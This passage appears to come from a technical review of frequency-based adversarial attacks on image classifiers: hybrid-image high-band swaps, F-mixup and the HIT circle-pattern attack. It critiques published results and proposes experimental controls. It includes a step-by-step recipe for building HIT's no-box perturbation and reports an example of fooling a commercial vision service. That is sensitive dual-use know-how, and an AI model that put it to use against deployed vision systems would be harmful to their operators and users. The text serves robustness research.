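Under these assumptions, the image keeps about two thirds of the source's fine detail and gains the donor's at about one third strength. At a budget of 25.5, the two would be nearly equal. Real high bands have more values near zero and more extreme values than a bell curve, but a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked, gives a similar factor of 0.30 at a budget of 16 with the same RMS. A "replaced" high band in a paper with such a budget is therefore a mixture, and the source may still be the stronger part.

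For the same reason, it matters whether a test used a clip at all. The formula Wang and colleagues print for their bull mastiff swap has no clip, although the one for LFAA does. If they ran the swap as printed, those images changed by far more than 16 levels, and the success rates should not be compared with results under that budget.

An attacker could instead meet the budget by scaling down the whole perturbation. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) clips the perturbation at each pixel for an L-infinity limit and multiplies the whole perturbation by one factor for an L2 limit. Scaling preserves the perturbation's pattern, but under an L-infinity limit the largest change determines the factor. If that change is 120 levels, a budget of 16 requires a factor of 0.13, which reduces an RMS of 36 to about 5. Clipping, which both HIT and LFAA use, would leave the same perturbation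 with an RMS of about 14.

Clipping at the end also wastes some of the budget. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) makes this point about a different family of attacks, which limit the sum of all changes. Clipping a finished perturbation removes part of it without letting the optimiser move that part elsewhere, so the paper enforces its limits at every step and uses late clipping only as a control. A swap between two photographs has no optimiser, so it can only be clipped at the end. LFAA includes the clip in its generator's training loss, so training can favour patterns that still work after clipping.

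The finished values must also lie between 0 and 255, which requires a second clip. A source pixel at 250 can rise by only 5 levels, whatever the budget. In bright and dark areas, this clip makes the perturbation look more like the source image. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows this with a picture of a lemon, where the clipped perturbation had colours and contours closer to the original image than the unclipped one. The study omitted this clip because it exaggerated how recognisable the perturbations were. The same artefact could mislead someone who inspects a hybrid's perturbation for traces of the donor's class.

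Saving the image rounds every pixel value to a whole number. With a budget of 25.5, the largest whole-number change allowed is 25, but rounding can turn a change of 25.5 into 26. JPEG compression alters the values again and can push the change over any budget. The safe way to check is to save the image in a lossless format, reload it and measure its largest difference from the source.

### The weight lambda

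HIT adds one adjustable number to the swap. In the notation used so far, its formula is

$$x^{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(G*x + \lambda\,(d - G*d)\big).$$

The donor $d$ is a drawn pattern as large as the image. Zhang and colleagues call it an adversarial patch, but it is unrelated to the usual adversarial patch attacks, which cover part of an image with a conspicuous sticker. The perturbation is $\lambda\, d_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{high}}$, clipped to the budget, where $\lambda$ weights the donor's high band. The default, $\lambda = 1$, swaps the high bands without rescaling the donor's.

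The six-pixel row shows what other values do under a budget of 8:

| $\lambda$ | Perturbation before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 15, −15, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8, −8, 0, 0 |
| 1 | −5, 10, 5, −5, −10, 5 | −5, 8, 5, −5, −8, 5 |
| 2 | −10, 20, −5, 5, −20, 10 | −8, 8, −5, 5, −8, 8 |
| 10 | −50, 100, −85, 85, −100, 50 | −8, 8, −8, 8, −8, 8 |

At zero, the attack only blurs the source. At 10, every pixel moves by the full budget, up where the donor's high band is positive and down where it is negative. The source's own detail no longer affects the perturbation, so the attack has stopped removing it and simply adds a two-level version of the donor's pattern:

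$$\delta \to \epsilon \,\text{sign}(d_{\text{high}}) \quad \text{as } \lambda \text{ grows}.$$

The expression resembles the fast gradient sign method, with a drawing in place of the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 10 and found that success rose at first, levelled off by $\lambda = 1$ and then dropped slightly. They found the plateau a little surprising, because a larger weight increases the average perturbation. They suggested that it might occur because HIT doesn't depend on any network's gradient, or because the networks' activation functions cut off negative values. A simpler possible explanation is saturation. Once most pixels have reached the budget, a larger weight can hardly change the image, and the changes it does make mean that less of the source's detail is removed.

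At the default weight, however, HIT must change some pixels by less than the full budget. If every pixel changed by the full budget, blurring the source first would make no difference to the finished image, yet Zhang and colleagues found that blurring raised the success rate. Removing the source's high-frequency band and adding the new one therefore both seem to affect the result. A tester can measure how much of the image reaches the budget by counting the share of pixel values that changed by exactly plus or minus that amount.

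### How clipping spreads the change across frequencies

Unlike blurring, clipping creates new waves, because it flattens a wave's peaks and leaves the rest unchanged. If a wave has 20 cycles per image width and an amplitude of 48 levels, clipping it to a budget of 16 levels leaves something close to a square wave, with flat tops and steep sides. A square wave contains the original frequency and odd multiples of it. Here, about 20 levels of amplitude remain at 20 cycles, and a new wave of about 6 levels appears at 60 cycles, with weaker ones at 100 and above.

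Clipping a mixture of waves also moves some energy to lower frequencies. If a perturbation contains waves at 20 and 32 cycles, clipping it produces, among others, a wave at $2 \times 20 - 32 = 8$ cycles. That is below the cutoff of 14, in the band the attack was supposed to leave unchanged. In the bell-curve estimate above, this kind of distortion makes up about a fifth of the clipped perturbation's energy, spread over both the original frequencies and new ones.

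Zhang, Luo and colleagues tried two methods for attacking chosen frequency bands of ImageNet pictures. The first masks the gradient's spectrum to keep one band, takes the sign of the result and clips it, but the last two steps move part of the change into other frequencies. The second drops both steps and scales each update so that its average absolute change equals a fixed step size. This keeps the perturbation in its band but doesn't limit the change to any single pixel, and they report that at lower frequencies the result is more noticeable than the first method's.

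A tester who needs to meet both a strict band and a strict budget can remove the unwanted frequencies with a hard mask, clip the perturbation to the budget, and repeat until neither step changes it much. This works because both conditions define convex sets, and a perturbation of zero satisfies both. The result will usually be weaker than a perturbation clipped only once.

Even before clipping, a Gaussian swap slightly changes frequencies below the cutoff, because the boundary between the bands is gradual. Anyone claiming that a network failed because of high frequencies alone should therefore base that claim on the spectrum of the final perturbation, after both clips and rounding.

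## Taking the high band from a photograph of another class

The simplest donor is another photograph. Using one requires no training and no access to the target network, and its high band contains detail from a real object. The attack was weak in the published tests. A single donor photograph caused errors on between a quarter and two fifths of the images, averaged over the networks tested, and the networks rarely gave the hybrid the donor's label.

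### One bull mastiff and 1,000 photographs

Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced each one's high band with the high band of the same bull mastiff photograph, and ran the resulting images through five networks. The last column below is the targeted rate divided by the untargeted rate.

| Network | Any wrong label | "Bull mastiff" | Share of errors that were "bull mastiff" |
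|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 21.4% | 6.1% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| VGG-19 | 35.4% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 41.5% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.5% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

The targeted rates amount to 61 of 1,000 images for ResNet-101 and between 3 and 16 for the other networks. Three or four images is almost no effect, because a sample drawn from all of ImageNet may well already contain a bull mastiff and a few similar dogs that a network could mistake for one.

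ResNet-101 differed from the other networks. It made the fewest errors, but in more than a quarter of them it predicted the donor's label. The paper doesn't explain why, and results from a single donor can't establish the cause. ResNet-101 may follow donor detail more closely than the other networks do, or it may do so only for this photograph.

The untargeted rates are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't say whether they first discarded photographs that the networks already misclassified. Networks of this generation mislabel roughly 20 to 30% of unaltered ImageNet validation photographs. If those photographs were kept, ResNet-101's 21.4% is no worse than its normal error rate, and the swap raised the error rates of the other four networks by perhaps 10 to 15 percentage points.

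The paper also claims that its targeted results beat several existing methods, including MI-FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign step with momentum. For MI-FGSM, this holds only when the examples are made on one network and tested on another. In the main comparison, these transferred examples had targeted success rates of 0.1 to 0.8%, while MI-FGSM succeeded at least 98% of the time on the network used to make them. Even the transferred examples scored 0.3 and 0.4% on DenseNet-121, about the same as the bull mastiff's 0.3%. The comparison may also be unequal, because MI-FGSM had to stay within a budget of 16, while the printed formula for the swap has no clipping step.

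### Four donors under a budget

Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of the test. They put four ImageNet photographs in place of HIT's drawn pattern, with a budget of 16, and attacked images that all ten of their networks had labelled correctly beforehand. The donors were a robin, a Norfolk terrier, the fungus *Grifola frondosa*, which grows in overlapping frilled caps, and a capitulum, which in ImageNet means an ear of grain, especially corn. These are the untargeted success rates, in per cent:

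| Network | Robin | Terrier | Fungus | Capitulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 11.7 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 30.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 16.6 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 29.0 |
| WideResNet-101 | 17.1 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 19.8 | 28.1 | 29.3 | 26.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 18.7 | 27.9 | 33.0 | 37.2 |
| PNASNet | 25.7 | 34.6 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| VGG-19 | 27.4 | 33.0 | 37.9 | 46.5 |
| ShuffleNet-v2 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 46.1 | 41.0 |
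| MobileNet-v2 | 33.5 | 39.5 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 48.8 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| Average | 25.7 | 33.1 | 36.6 | 39.0 |

The choice of network made more difference than the choice of donor. Averaged over the four photographs, the rate ranged from 20% for SENet to 56% for SqueezeNet, and the three networks designed to be small and run with little compute were the easiest to fool. An average over ten networks therefore depends heavily on which ten are chosen. Zhang and colleagues considered all four donors failures because their own drawn patterns reached 70% or more at the same budget.

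The terrier's results also bear on whether Wang and colleagues clipped their images. Both papers used a dog as donor, and three of the four networks they roughly share gave similar rates (33.0% and 35.4% for VGG-19, 28.1% and 32.5% for Inception-v3, and 39.5% and 41.5% for MobileNet-v2). Only DenseNet-121 differed much, at 27.9% and 40.1%. An unclipped swap at $k = 4$ makes a change two to three times as large as a budget of 16 allows, so it should have produced much higher rates than the terrier did. Wang and colleagues may have clipped these images without reporting it, or used a narrower filter. They state $k = 4$ only for the generator they trained later, so the paper doesn't settle the question. It would be worth repeating the test both with and without clipping.

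### Why textured donors do better

The robin was the weakest donor on all ten networks, and the fungus was stronger than the terrier on all ten. The capitulum was the strongest on six and tied with the fungus on PNASNet. Four photographs are too few to establish a rule, but the order is consistent with how clipping changes a donor's high band.

In a typical photograph of a bird, much of the background is out of focus, so the high band is nearly empty there. In those areas, swapping in the bird's high band only removes the source's own detail. The high band is strong along the bird's outline, but the outline covers few pixels, and clipping weakens it. By contrast, the rows of grains on an ear of corn give it moderate detail over its whole surface.

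Suppose the source is smooth and two donors have high bands with the same energy. The first donor changes every pixel by 16 levels, and the second changes only one pixel in ten, by about 51 levels. Limiting the change at each pixel to 16 levels keeps all of the first donor's energy but removes 90% of the second's. Without that limit, a full swap would add the same energy from either donor.

A texture, such as a patch of corn grains, also looks much the same wherever it falls in the picture, whereas the line of a bird's back is hard to recognize without a wing and a head in the right places around it. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so a repeated texture triggers the same responses many times.

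Zhang and colleagues describe the fungus and the capitulum as rich in texture, but they don't report how strong the four high bands are, so strength alone might explain the donors' ranking. A tester can check this by choosing a weight $\lambda$ for each donor so that all the finished perturbations have the same RMS. If the capitulum still does better, the arrangement of its detail matters as well as the amount.

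### F-mixup

F-mixup, the attack that Li and colleagues presented before HIT, swaps a ring of frequencies instead of everything above a cutoff. For a source $x_i$ and a donor $x_j$, the hybrid is

$$\tilde{x}_i = \text{bsf}(x_i;\, r_l, r_h) + \text{bpf}(x_j;\, r_l, r_h).$$

The band-stop filter, bsf, removes the frequencies between $r_l$ and $r_h$ from the source, and the band-pass filter, bpf, keeps only those frequencies from the donor. Both limits are fractions of the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent along a row or column. A frequency of $R$ cycles per image width corresponds to $r = 2R/M$, where $M$ is the width in pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, $r = 0.5$ means 8 cycles per image width and $r = 1$ means 16.

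The attacker starts with an image that the network labels correctly, transforms it and a donor into their component waves, replaces the image's ring with the donor's, and converts the result back into a picture. The attack succeeds if the network's top label changes and the L2 norm of the perturbation stays below a limit $\rho$. An attacker who sees only the top label can still run a simple search, trying another donor or a wider ring whenever the label stays the same.

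Li and colleagues rely on the fact that natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies, so exchanging a high-frequency ring changes the image little in L2 norm. The size of the change depends on the ring. By the earlier $1/f^2$ estimate, swapping the top octave of a 32-pixel image, from 8 to 16 cycles, replaces about a quarter of its contrast energy, which is not a small change.

"High frequency" also means something different on images this small. The finest detail in a CIFAR-10 image is 16 cycles along a row or column, while HIT's cutoff on a 299-pixel image is 14 cycles. Nearly everything F-mixup can exchange on CIFAR-10 would therefore be in the low band of an ImageNet hybrid, so results on one dataset can't be applied to the other without a new test.

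Li and colleagues attacked VGG16 with F-mixup and four other methods: the fast gradient sign method; mixup, which blends two whole pictures; QL, which estimates a gradient from queries; and SimBA, which tries small random changes one at a time. They plotted success against the L2 norm and report that F-mixup has great advantages over existing attacks. The comparison with mixup comes closest to testing the hybrid idea, since both methods add material from a second photograph, but most of mixup's L2 norm comes from coarse content. These results can't be compared with HIT's rates, which were measured under an L-infinity budget with a single attempt per image.

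Trying several donors per image can raise the success rate a great deal. If each donor fooled a network on a third of the images, and the donors' successes were independent, at least one of ten donors would succeed on 98% of the images. The real gain would be smaller because successes overlap, since the network is close to misclassifying some images whatever the donor. A tester who searches over donors should still report how many they tried.

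Li and colleagues also found that deeper convolutional networks concentrate more on high frequencies. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) found a difference in the other direction on ImageNet. It measured normalized accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on low-pass images divided by its accuracy on unaltered ones. As the filter admitted more fine detail, this ratio began to flatten for ResNet-200 while it was still climbing steeply for ResNet-6, so the shallower network relied more on fine detail. The HIT table doesn't support the claim about depth either, since the 152-layer ResNet was harder to fool than the 19-layer VGG. These experiments measure different things on different images, but depth alone doesn't reliably predict which networks a photographic donor will fool.

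### Two controls

A hybrid can cause an error for any of three reasons: it has lost some of the source's detail, it has gained unfamiliar detail that may act as noise, or the new detail comes from a donor photograph of another class. Only errors caused by the third support the claim that the network "followed the donor", but an untargeted success rate counts errors from all three.

Losing detail causes many errors on its own. *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency* (2020) tested a trained network on blurred pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet whose pictures are 64 pixels wide. A Gaussian blur with a sigma of half a pixel cut accuracy from 71.41% to about 59% for every kernel size except the smallest. That filter's cutoff is about 24 cycles per image width, so it removed much less of the scene than HIT's filter does.

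*RAIN* (2020) removed increasing amounts of high-frequency content from STL10 and ImageNet pictures and also saw accuracy fall. It rescaled each picture's energy after filtering, so a weaker signal alone doesn't explain the drop. Object detection suffered too. In *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and naming objects, fell from 35.6% to 27.5% on the low band alone and to 10.7% on the high band alone. Some objects, however, scored better after blurring removed their fine detail.

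The first control is therefore to score the same images with the low band alone and the same clip:

$$x^{\text{low only}} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}(G * x).$$

This is the HIT formula with $\lambda = 0$. It is slightly too harsh as a control, because the clip acts differently when there is no donor. If the source's high band follows a bell curve with an RMS of 25 levels, clipping at 16 removes about 48% of it, while in the full hybrid, where the donor takes up part of the budget, the figure is about 35%. A closer match subtracts a fixed fraction $a$ of the source's high band, with $a$ estimated from the finished hybrid:

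$$a = -\frac{\langle \delta,\, x_{\text{high}}\rangle}{\|x_{\text{high}}\|_2^2}.$$

This works when the two high bands are uncorrelated, as they nearly are for unrelated photographs. The image $x - a\,x_{\text{high}}$ is then missing as much of the source's detail as the hybrid is, with none of the other photograph's detail added.

The second control scrambles the donor's high band to make it unrecognisable. The tester takes the band's Fourier transform, keeps the amplitude of each frequency and shifts its phase by a random amount. The shifts are the same in all three colour channels, and opposite frequencies get opposite shifts so that the result is a real-valued image. The scrambled band has the same energy at every frequency as the original, but no muzzle, ears or fur.

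Scrambling also spreads the energy evenly over the picture, so clipping removes less of it. The outline donor described earlier, with 51 levels at one pixel in ten, keeps 10% of its energy under a budget of 16. Its scrambled version would roughly follow a bell curve with an RMS of 16 and keep about 52%. Without a correction, the control would be a stronger perturbation than the attack. The tester should lower the weight on the scrambled band until both finished perturbations have the same RMS.

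Alternatively, shuffling square blocks of the donor keeps local texture but breaks up shapes. The seams between blocks add false edges, so the blocks should fade into one another. Comparing the two kinds of scrambling can show whether the network responds to the donor's texture or its outlines.

Suppose the low band alone fools a network on 20% of the images, the scrambled donor on 30% and the real donor on 33%. Only the 3-point difference between the scrambled and real donors would be evidence that the donor's recognisable content contributes to the attack. To test a claim that the attack is targeted, the tester makes the same comparison using the share of images given the donor's label, with the share of unaltered images that already get that label as the baseline.

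Wang and colleagues report neither control for the bull mastiff swap. The F-mixup poster compares its method with other attacks, but not with just removing the source's ring or using a scrambled donor.

Zhang and colleagues ran some of the relevant tests, but none with a scrambled donor. They measured accuracy on the low band alone for different kernel sizes, but without clipping. One of their plots includes images that were only blurred and then clipped to 16, but it accompanies their tests of noise and drawn patterns, not the photographs. When they added drawn patterns to blurred and unblurred sources, blurring first raised the average success rate by 3 to 6 points. This is the effect of removing detail when a strong pattern is also present, so it can't be subtracted from the robin's 25.7%.

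The difference in fooling rates between donors is better evidence that the donor matters than any single rate. All four tests used the same filter, the same budget and the same kind of source images, yet the capitulum photograph fooled the networks 13 percentage points more often than the robin photograph. Blurring alone can't explain that gap, but a difference in the strength of the added detail could.

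### Why the donor's class seldom wins

Zhang and colleagues say that replacing the drawn pattern with a clean photograph of the target class does not produce an effective targeted attack. They cite the four-donor test, but it lists only untargeted rates, so the bull mastiff figures are better evidence. Their drawn circles, which depict nothing, did lead several networks to one label, "shower curtain".

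A photograph's high band contains information about its class. Zhang and colleagues show an image that Inception-v3 classified correctly with more confidence from the high band alone than from the whole picture. They note that this isn't true of every image, but on average the high band became easier to classify than the low band once the kernel was large enough. The kernel they print would leave a faint copy of the whole scene in the high band, which may have made it easier to classify. Even so, a network that recognises a donor's high band on its own may no longer recognise it once it is added to another picture.

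Misalignment is one likely cause. If the source shows a teapot, the hybrid has the mastiff's muzzle and ears as thin lines over the teapot's blurred shape and colours. The dog's fawn coat and dark face are missing because they were in the donor's low band, which isn't used. Oliva and colleagues had to line up the features of two faces to make a clean hybrid for human viewers, but a single donor used for 1,000 different photographs will line up with very few of them.

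The donor photograph is also only one example of its class. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the high band contains detail from one dog in one pose and from the grass, fence or carpet behind it, and much of that detail is unrelated to the breed. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument for their generator, which learns a pattern for the class from many images and so depends less on any single one.

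Clipping the change to a budget weakens the donor further. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, a budget of 16 leaves the donor's detail about half as strong as the source's, and the source also keeps its whole low band, so the evidence for the original class is stronger at every scale. But if Wang and colleagues ran their swap as printed, they replaced the high band completely, and four of the five networks still gave the donor's label less than 2% of the time. In that case, clipping can't fully explain why the donor's label is so rare.

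The scoring rule also leaves some of the donor's influence uncounted. ImageNet has more than 100 classes for dog breeds, and a hybrid labelled with the wrong breed, such as "boxer" or "Great Dane", counts as a targeted failure even though the donor's detail has plainly affected the label. A tester can use only source images without dogs, count how often the network assigns any dog label, and compare that with the count for the scrambled donor. A rise in dog labels would show that the donor's detail carries over but is too weak or too jumbled to identify the breed.

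Taking the high band from a donor photograph of the source image's own class can test the misalignment explanation. If a teapot image given a second teapot's high band causes nearly as many errors as one given a bull mastiff's, the network is mostly reacting to detail that doesn't fit the shape beneath it, and the donor's class matters little.

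## Taking the high band from a drawn pattern

The donor can also be a drawing. In the HIT paper, a pattern of small concentric circles fooled the ten networks on an average of 88.67% of the images, compared with 39% for the best donor photograph, the capitulum. Both used the same filter and a budget of 16.

Computer-generated patterns had fooled image classifiers before. Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, attacked ImageNet networks with procedural noise, meaning formulas that graphics programs use to generate textures. One of their recipes starts with Perlin noise, a smooth random landscape $S(x,y)$, and passes it through a sine:

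$$\sin\big(2\pi\phi\, S(x,y)\big).$$

The sine turns every slope of the landscape into light and dark bands, and a larger $\phi$ packs the bands closer together. Making such a pattern requires no network. Co and colleagues tested their patterns on 5,000 ImageNet validation images and found that a single pattern could fool a network on up to 90% of them. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) added two more families, Simplex and Worley noise, partly to avoid flaws in how Perlin noise renders.

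Unlike these attacks, HIT repeats one regular drawing across the image and removes some of the source's high band to make room for the drawing.

### From a drawing to an attack

For a source image 299 pixels wide, the default procedure is as follows:

1. Draw twelve concentric circles on a canvas of 600 by 600 pixels and crop it to 300 by 300. Squares and rhombuses also work, but less well.
2. Shrink the crop to a tile of 50 by 50 pixels, and lay out six rows of six tiles to fill 300 by 300 pixels again.
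3. Resize the tiled pattern to 299 by 299 pixels.
4. Blur the pattern with the 17 by 17 Gaussian filter and subtract the blurred copy, which leaves the pattern's high band.
5. Blur the source with the same filter, add the pattern's high band, and clip every change to the budget.

An attacker does the first four steps only once, because the pattern is the same for every source. The perturbation still varies a little from image to image, since the last step also removes some of each source's detail. The weight $\lambda$ on the pattern stays at 1, where the success rate had already levelled off.

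Zhang and colleagues published the attack as a single script, `HIT.py`. It was written for Python 3.7 and PyTorch 1.5, so it may need some changes to run on current versions.

### Three properties of a good pattern

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a pattern should be regionally homogeneous, repeating and dense. They tested each property separately, with a budget of 16.

"Regionally homogeneous" means that neighbouring pixels change together, as they do along a drawn line. The test compared two kinds of noise. One raised or lowered scattered pixels at random by the full budget, and the other changed whole rows of pixels. For the same number of changed pixels, the row noise always fooled the networks more often, and the gap grew as that number increased.

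A likely reason is how convolutional networks process an image. For example, a 7×7 filter might have weights that are all 1 or −1, with the same sign along each row. If every pixel moves independently by $\epsilon$, the 49 contributions mostly cancel, and the typical response is $\sqrt{49}\,\epsilon = 7\epsilon$. If each row moves as a unit, the seven pixels in a row add up to $7\epsilon$ and only the seven row totals can cancel, so the typical response is $7\sqrt{7}\,\epsilon \approx 18.5\epsilon$. The row noise therefore excites this filter 2.6 times as strongly for the same budget.

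Horizontal rows would not activate a filter tuned to vertical lines. Circles may have done best because they contain lines in every direction, while squares contain lines in only two directions and rhombuses in another two. Zhang and colleagues leave the reason open, but they measured how far each shape disturbs a network halfway through its layers by comparing its responses there to 10,000 original images and to the attacked versions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of responses have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.69 for squares, 0.67 for rhombuses and 0.63 for circles.

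This measure ranks the shapes in a sensible order but poorly predicts which networks will fail. SENet had the third-lowest similarity under circles, at 0.56, yet it made the fewest errors of the ten networks. The halfway points of different networks are probably not comparable.

For the second property, repetition, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tiles. They also ran each version twice, once on the intact source and once on its low band. These are the average success rates for circles, in per cent:

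| Tiles | Tile width, pixels | Pattern added to the intact source | Pattern added to the source's low band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 300 | 58.91 | 64.76 |
| 2 × 2 | 150 | 76.97 | 80.44 |
| 3 × 3 | 100 | 81.83 | 85.19 |
| 4 × 4 | 75 | 83.43 | 87.40 |
| 5 × 5 | 60 | 84.41 | 88.45 |
| 6 × 6 | 50 | 84.72 | 88.67 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tiles. The rate may fall again when tiles are smaller than 50 pixels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the repeated resizing, which blurs the thin lines.

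The test does not isolate repetition, because shrinking a drawing to a sixth of its width also multiplies its spatial frequencies by six. If the twelve circles are evenly spaced out to the edge of the canvas, they make about 12 cycles per image width with one tile, just below the filter's cutoff, and about 72 with six tiles across. The improvement could come from the finer lines, the larger number of circle centres, or both. Drawing a single large set of rings with the same 4-pixel spacing as the small tiles would separate the two effects. If it works as well as the tiled version, repetition of the whole figure matters little.

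The density test has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues kept the 6 by 6 tiles and drew between 1 and 12 circles in each proto-pattern, their name for the original drawing. Success rose quickly, levelled off after 8 circles and was highest at 12, the largest number they tried. But a tile with one thin circle adds no detail to most pixels, so a sparse pattern also uses less of the budget, as the robin photograph did.

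Zhang and colleagues chose their defaults by comparing shapes, tile counts and densities on the same ten networks that they used for their main results. A real no-box attacker could not do this, because it requires seeing how the targets respond. The effect on the overall results is limited, since using 4 by 4 tiles instead of 6 by 6 would have lowered the success rate by only 1.3 percentage points. The choice matters more for a single network. PNASNet was most vulnerable to 3 by 3 tiles, with a success rate of 86.64%, compared with 82.12% for 6 by 6. Networks trained to resist attacks respond more to larger tiles.

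### How much the hybrid step adds

The last two columns of the table give the best available measure of how much removing the source's detail helps the attack. Blurring the source before adding the pattern raised the success rate from 84.72% to 88.67% with 6 by 6 tiles, and from 58.91% to 64.76% with a single tile.

The gain from blurring the source was larger on networks that were harder to fool. With 6 by 6 tiles, it was 7.4 points for WideResNet-101 and 6.1 for ResNet-152, but less than 1 point for MobileNet-v2 and SqueezeNet, which already failed on more than 96% of the images. On average, blurring fooled the networks on about a quarter of the previously unaffected images.

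HIT gets most of its strength from the drawn pattern. Adding the pattern to an unblurred photograph would reproduce most of the success rate, but the result would not be a hybrid image in the original sense, because the photograph would keep its whole high band. Even the blurred version is only partly a hybrid under this budget, because clipping restores much of the detail that the blur removed.

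### Results on ImageNet

The main experiments used 10,000 ImageNet images that all ten networks had labelled correctly. Zhang and colleagues compared HIT with an earlier no-box attack at a budget of 25.5 and with transfer-based attacks at a budget of 16.

The earlier attack comes from *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020). It trains small auto-encoders, networks that take in an image and output another, on a handful of pictures. In the strongest version, the auto-encoder learns to turn every picture of a class into the same example of that class, its prototype. The attacker then alters the source so that the auto-encoder's output moves away from the right prototype, and hopes that the alteration also misleads the target. Training takes up to 15,000 steps, and making the adversarial examples takes another 300.

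The strongest transfer-based attack in the comparison is PI-MI-DI²-FGSM, which combines the repeated gradient step with momentum, random resizing, and updates that spread over patches of neighbouring pixels. It did best when ResNet-152 was the surrogate model. The success rates are in per cent:

| Network | HIT, budget 16 | Transfer attack, budget 16 | HIT, budget 25.5 | Earlier no-box attack, budget 25.5 |
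|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 81.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 90.4 | 77.9 | 98.9 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | surrogate | 98.6 | 65.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.8 | 96.0 | 98.7 | 73.9 |
| WideResNet-101 | 79.3 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 66.9 |
| SENet | 70.3 | 86.1 | 93.6 | 57.6 |
| PNASNet | 82.1 | 78.0 | 97.0 | 55.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 98.3 | 90.8 | 99.6 | no result |
| ShuffleNet-v2 | 97.3 | 86.8 | 99.6 | no result |
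| MobileNet-v2 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 99.5 | 83.7 |
| Average | 88.67 | 88.84 | 98.13 | 68.74 |

The averages cover different sets of networks. The earlier no-box attack has no results for SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet, two of the easiest targets. On the eight networks with results for both attacks, HIT averages 97.8%, so its lead is 29.0 points instead of the reported 29.39. The transfer attack's average leaves out ResNet-152. On the remaining nine networks, HIT averages 88.8%, practically the same as the transfer attack.

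HIT and the transfer attack tied overall but did well on different models. The transfer attack did better on WideResNet, DenseNet and SENet, which, like ResNet-152, have connections that skip over layers, and HIT did better on the other six. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate model, the transfer attack's average fell to 65.33%. The transfer attack is therefore the better choice for an attacker who can guess the target's design, while HIT doesn't depend on that guess. These comparisons date from 2022, and *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, discussed below, includes several transfer attacks much stronger than the plain momentum method.

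Zhang and colleagues also report that the success rate levels off for most networks once the budget exceeds 16. For the networks that are harder to fool, it kept rising between 16 and 25.5, by 23 points for SENet and 17 for WideResNet, so the headline figure of 98.13% depends on the larger budget.

### Results on other classifiers

For the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, Zhang and colleagues lowered the budget to 10 and enlarged the tiles in proportion to the larger images, but otherwise kept their defaults. Keeping the defaults makes this a fairer test of a no-box attack, because they had already set the pattern's shape and density on other networks.

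HIT's success rate averaged 38.85% over nine classifiers, ranging from 24.53% for a bird classifier to 64.95% for a car classifier. The best competitor, BIA, trains a generator against an ImageNet network and uses it on other kinds of pictures. It averaged 48.05% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 35.50% with VGG-19. The drop from HIT's ImageNet results has at least two possible causes, the smaller budget and the different classifiers, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

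They also tried HIT on Google's Cloud Vision service, with a budget of 16 and no queries to refine the attack. For a photograph of a fish, the service's top five labels changed from "Fish", "Fin", "Seafood", "Ray-finned fish" and "Marine biology" to "Reptile", "Turtle", "Terrestrial Animal", "Pattern" and "Art". The last two reasonably describe what the attackers had added. The paper gives examples from this test but no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work on a commercial system of that time, but not how often.

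All ten ImageNet networks were convolutional, which leaves open how HIT performs on vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and compare the patches with one another. Transfer attacks made on convolutional networks generally do worse against transformers than against other convolutional networks. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), examples that MI-FGSM made on ResNeXt-50 fooled other convolutional networks on 46 to 69% of the images, but the transformers ViT and Swin on only 19% and 39%. BSR, one of the strongest attacks in the same table, reached at least 83% on every convolutional network but 48% on ViT.

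HIT might not lose as much, because part of that drop could come from the mismatch between a convolutional surrogate and a transformer target, and HIT has no surrogate. Repeating the pattern may also help. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) pushes many separate blocks of an image towards the same chosen label, and its relative improvement over ordinary targeted attacks was larger on transformers than on convolutional networks. The paper speculates that working in blocks suits the way a transformer processes an image. But it raised average success on three transformers only from 2.8% to 7.7% in the best case, and its blocks carry a pattern computed from a gradient, unlike HIT's. Someone testing a transformer should measure HIT directly and try several tile sizes, because the default was chosen for convolutional networks.

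### How visible the pattern is

A person can still recognise the scene after a HIT attack, but will usually notice the circles. On mid-grey, with a pixel value of 128, a budget of 16 lets the pattern alternate between 112 and 144. A typical screen's light output is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2, so the bright lines emit about 1.7 times as much light as the dark ones. At a budget of 25.5, they emit about 2.4 times as much.

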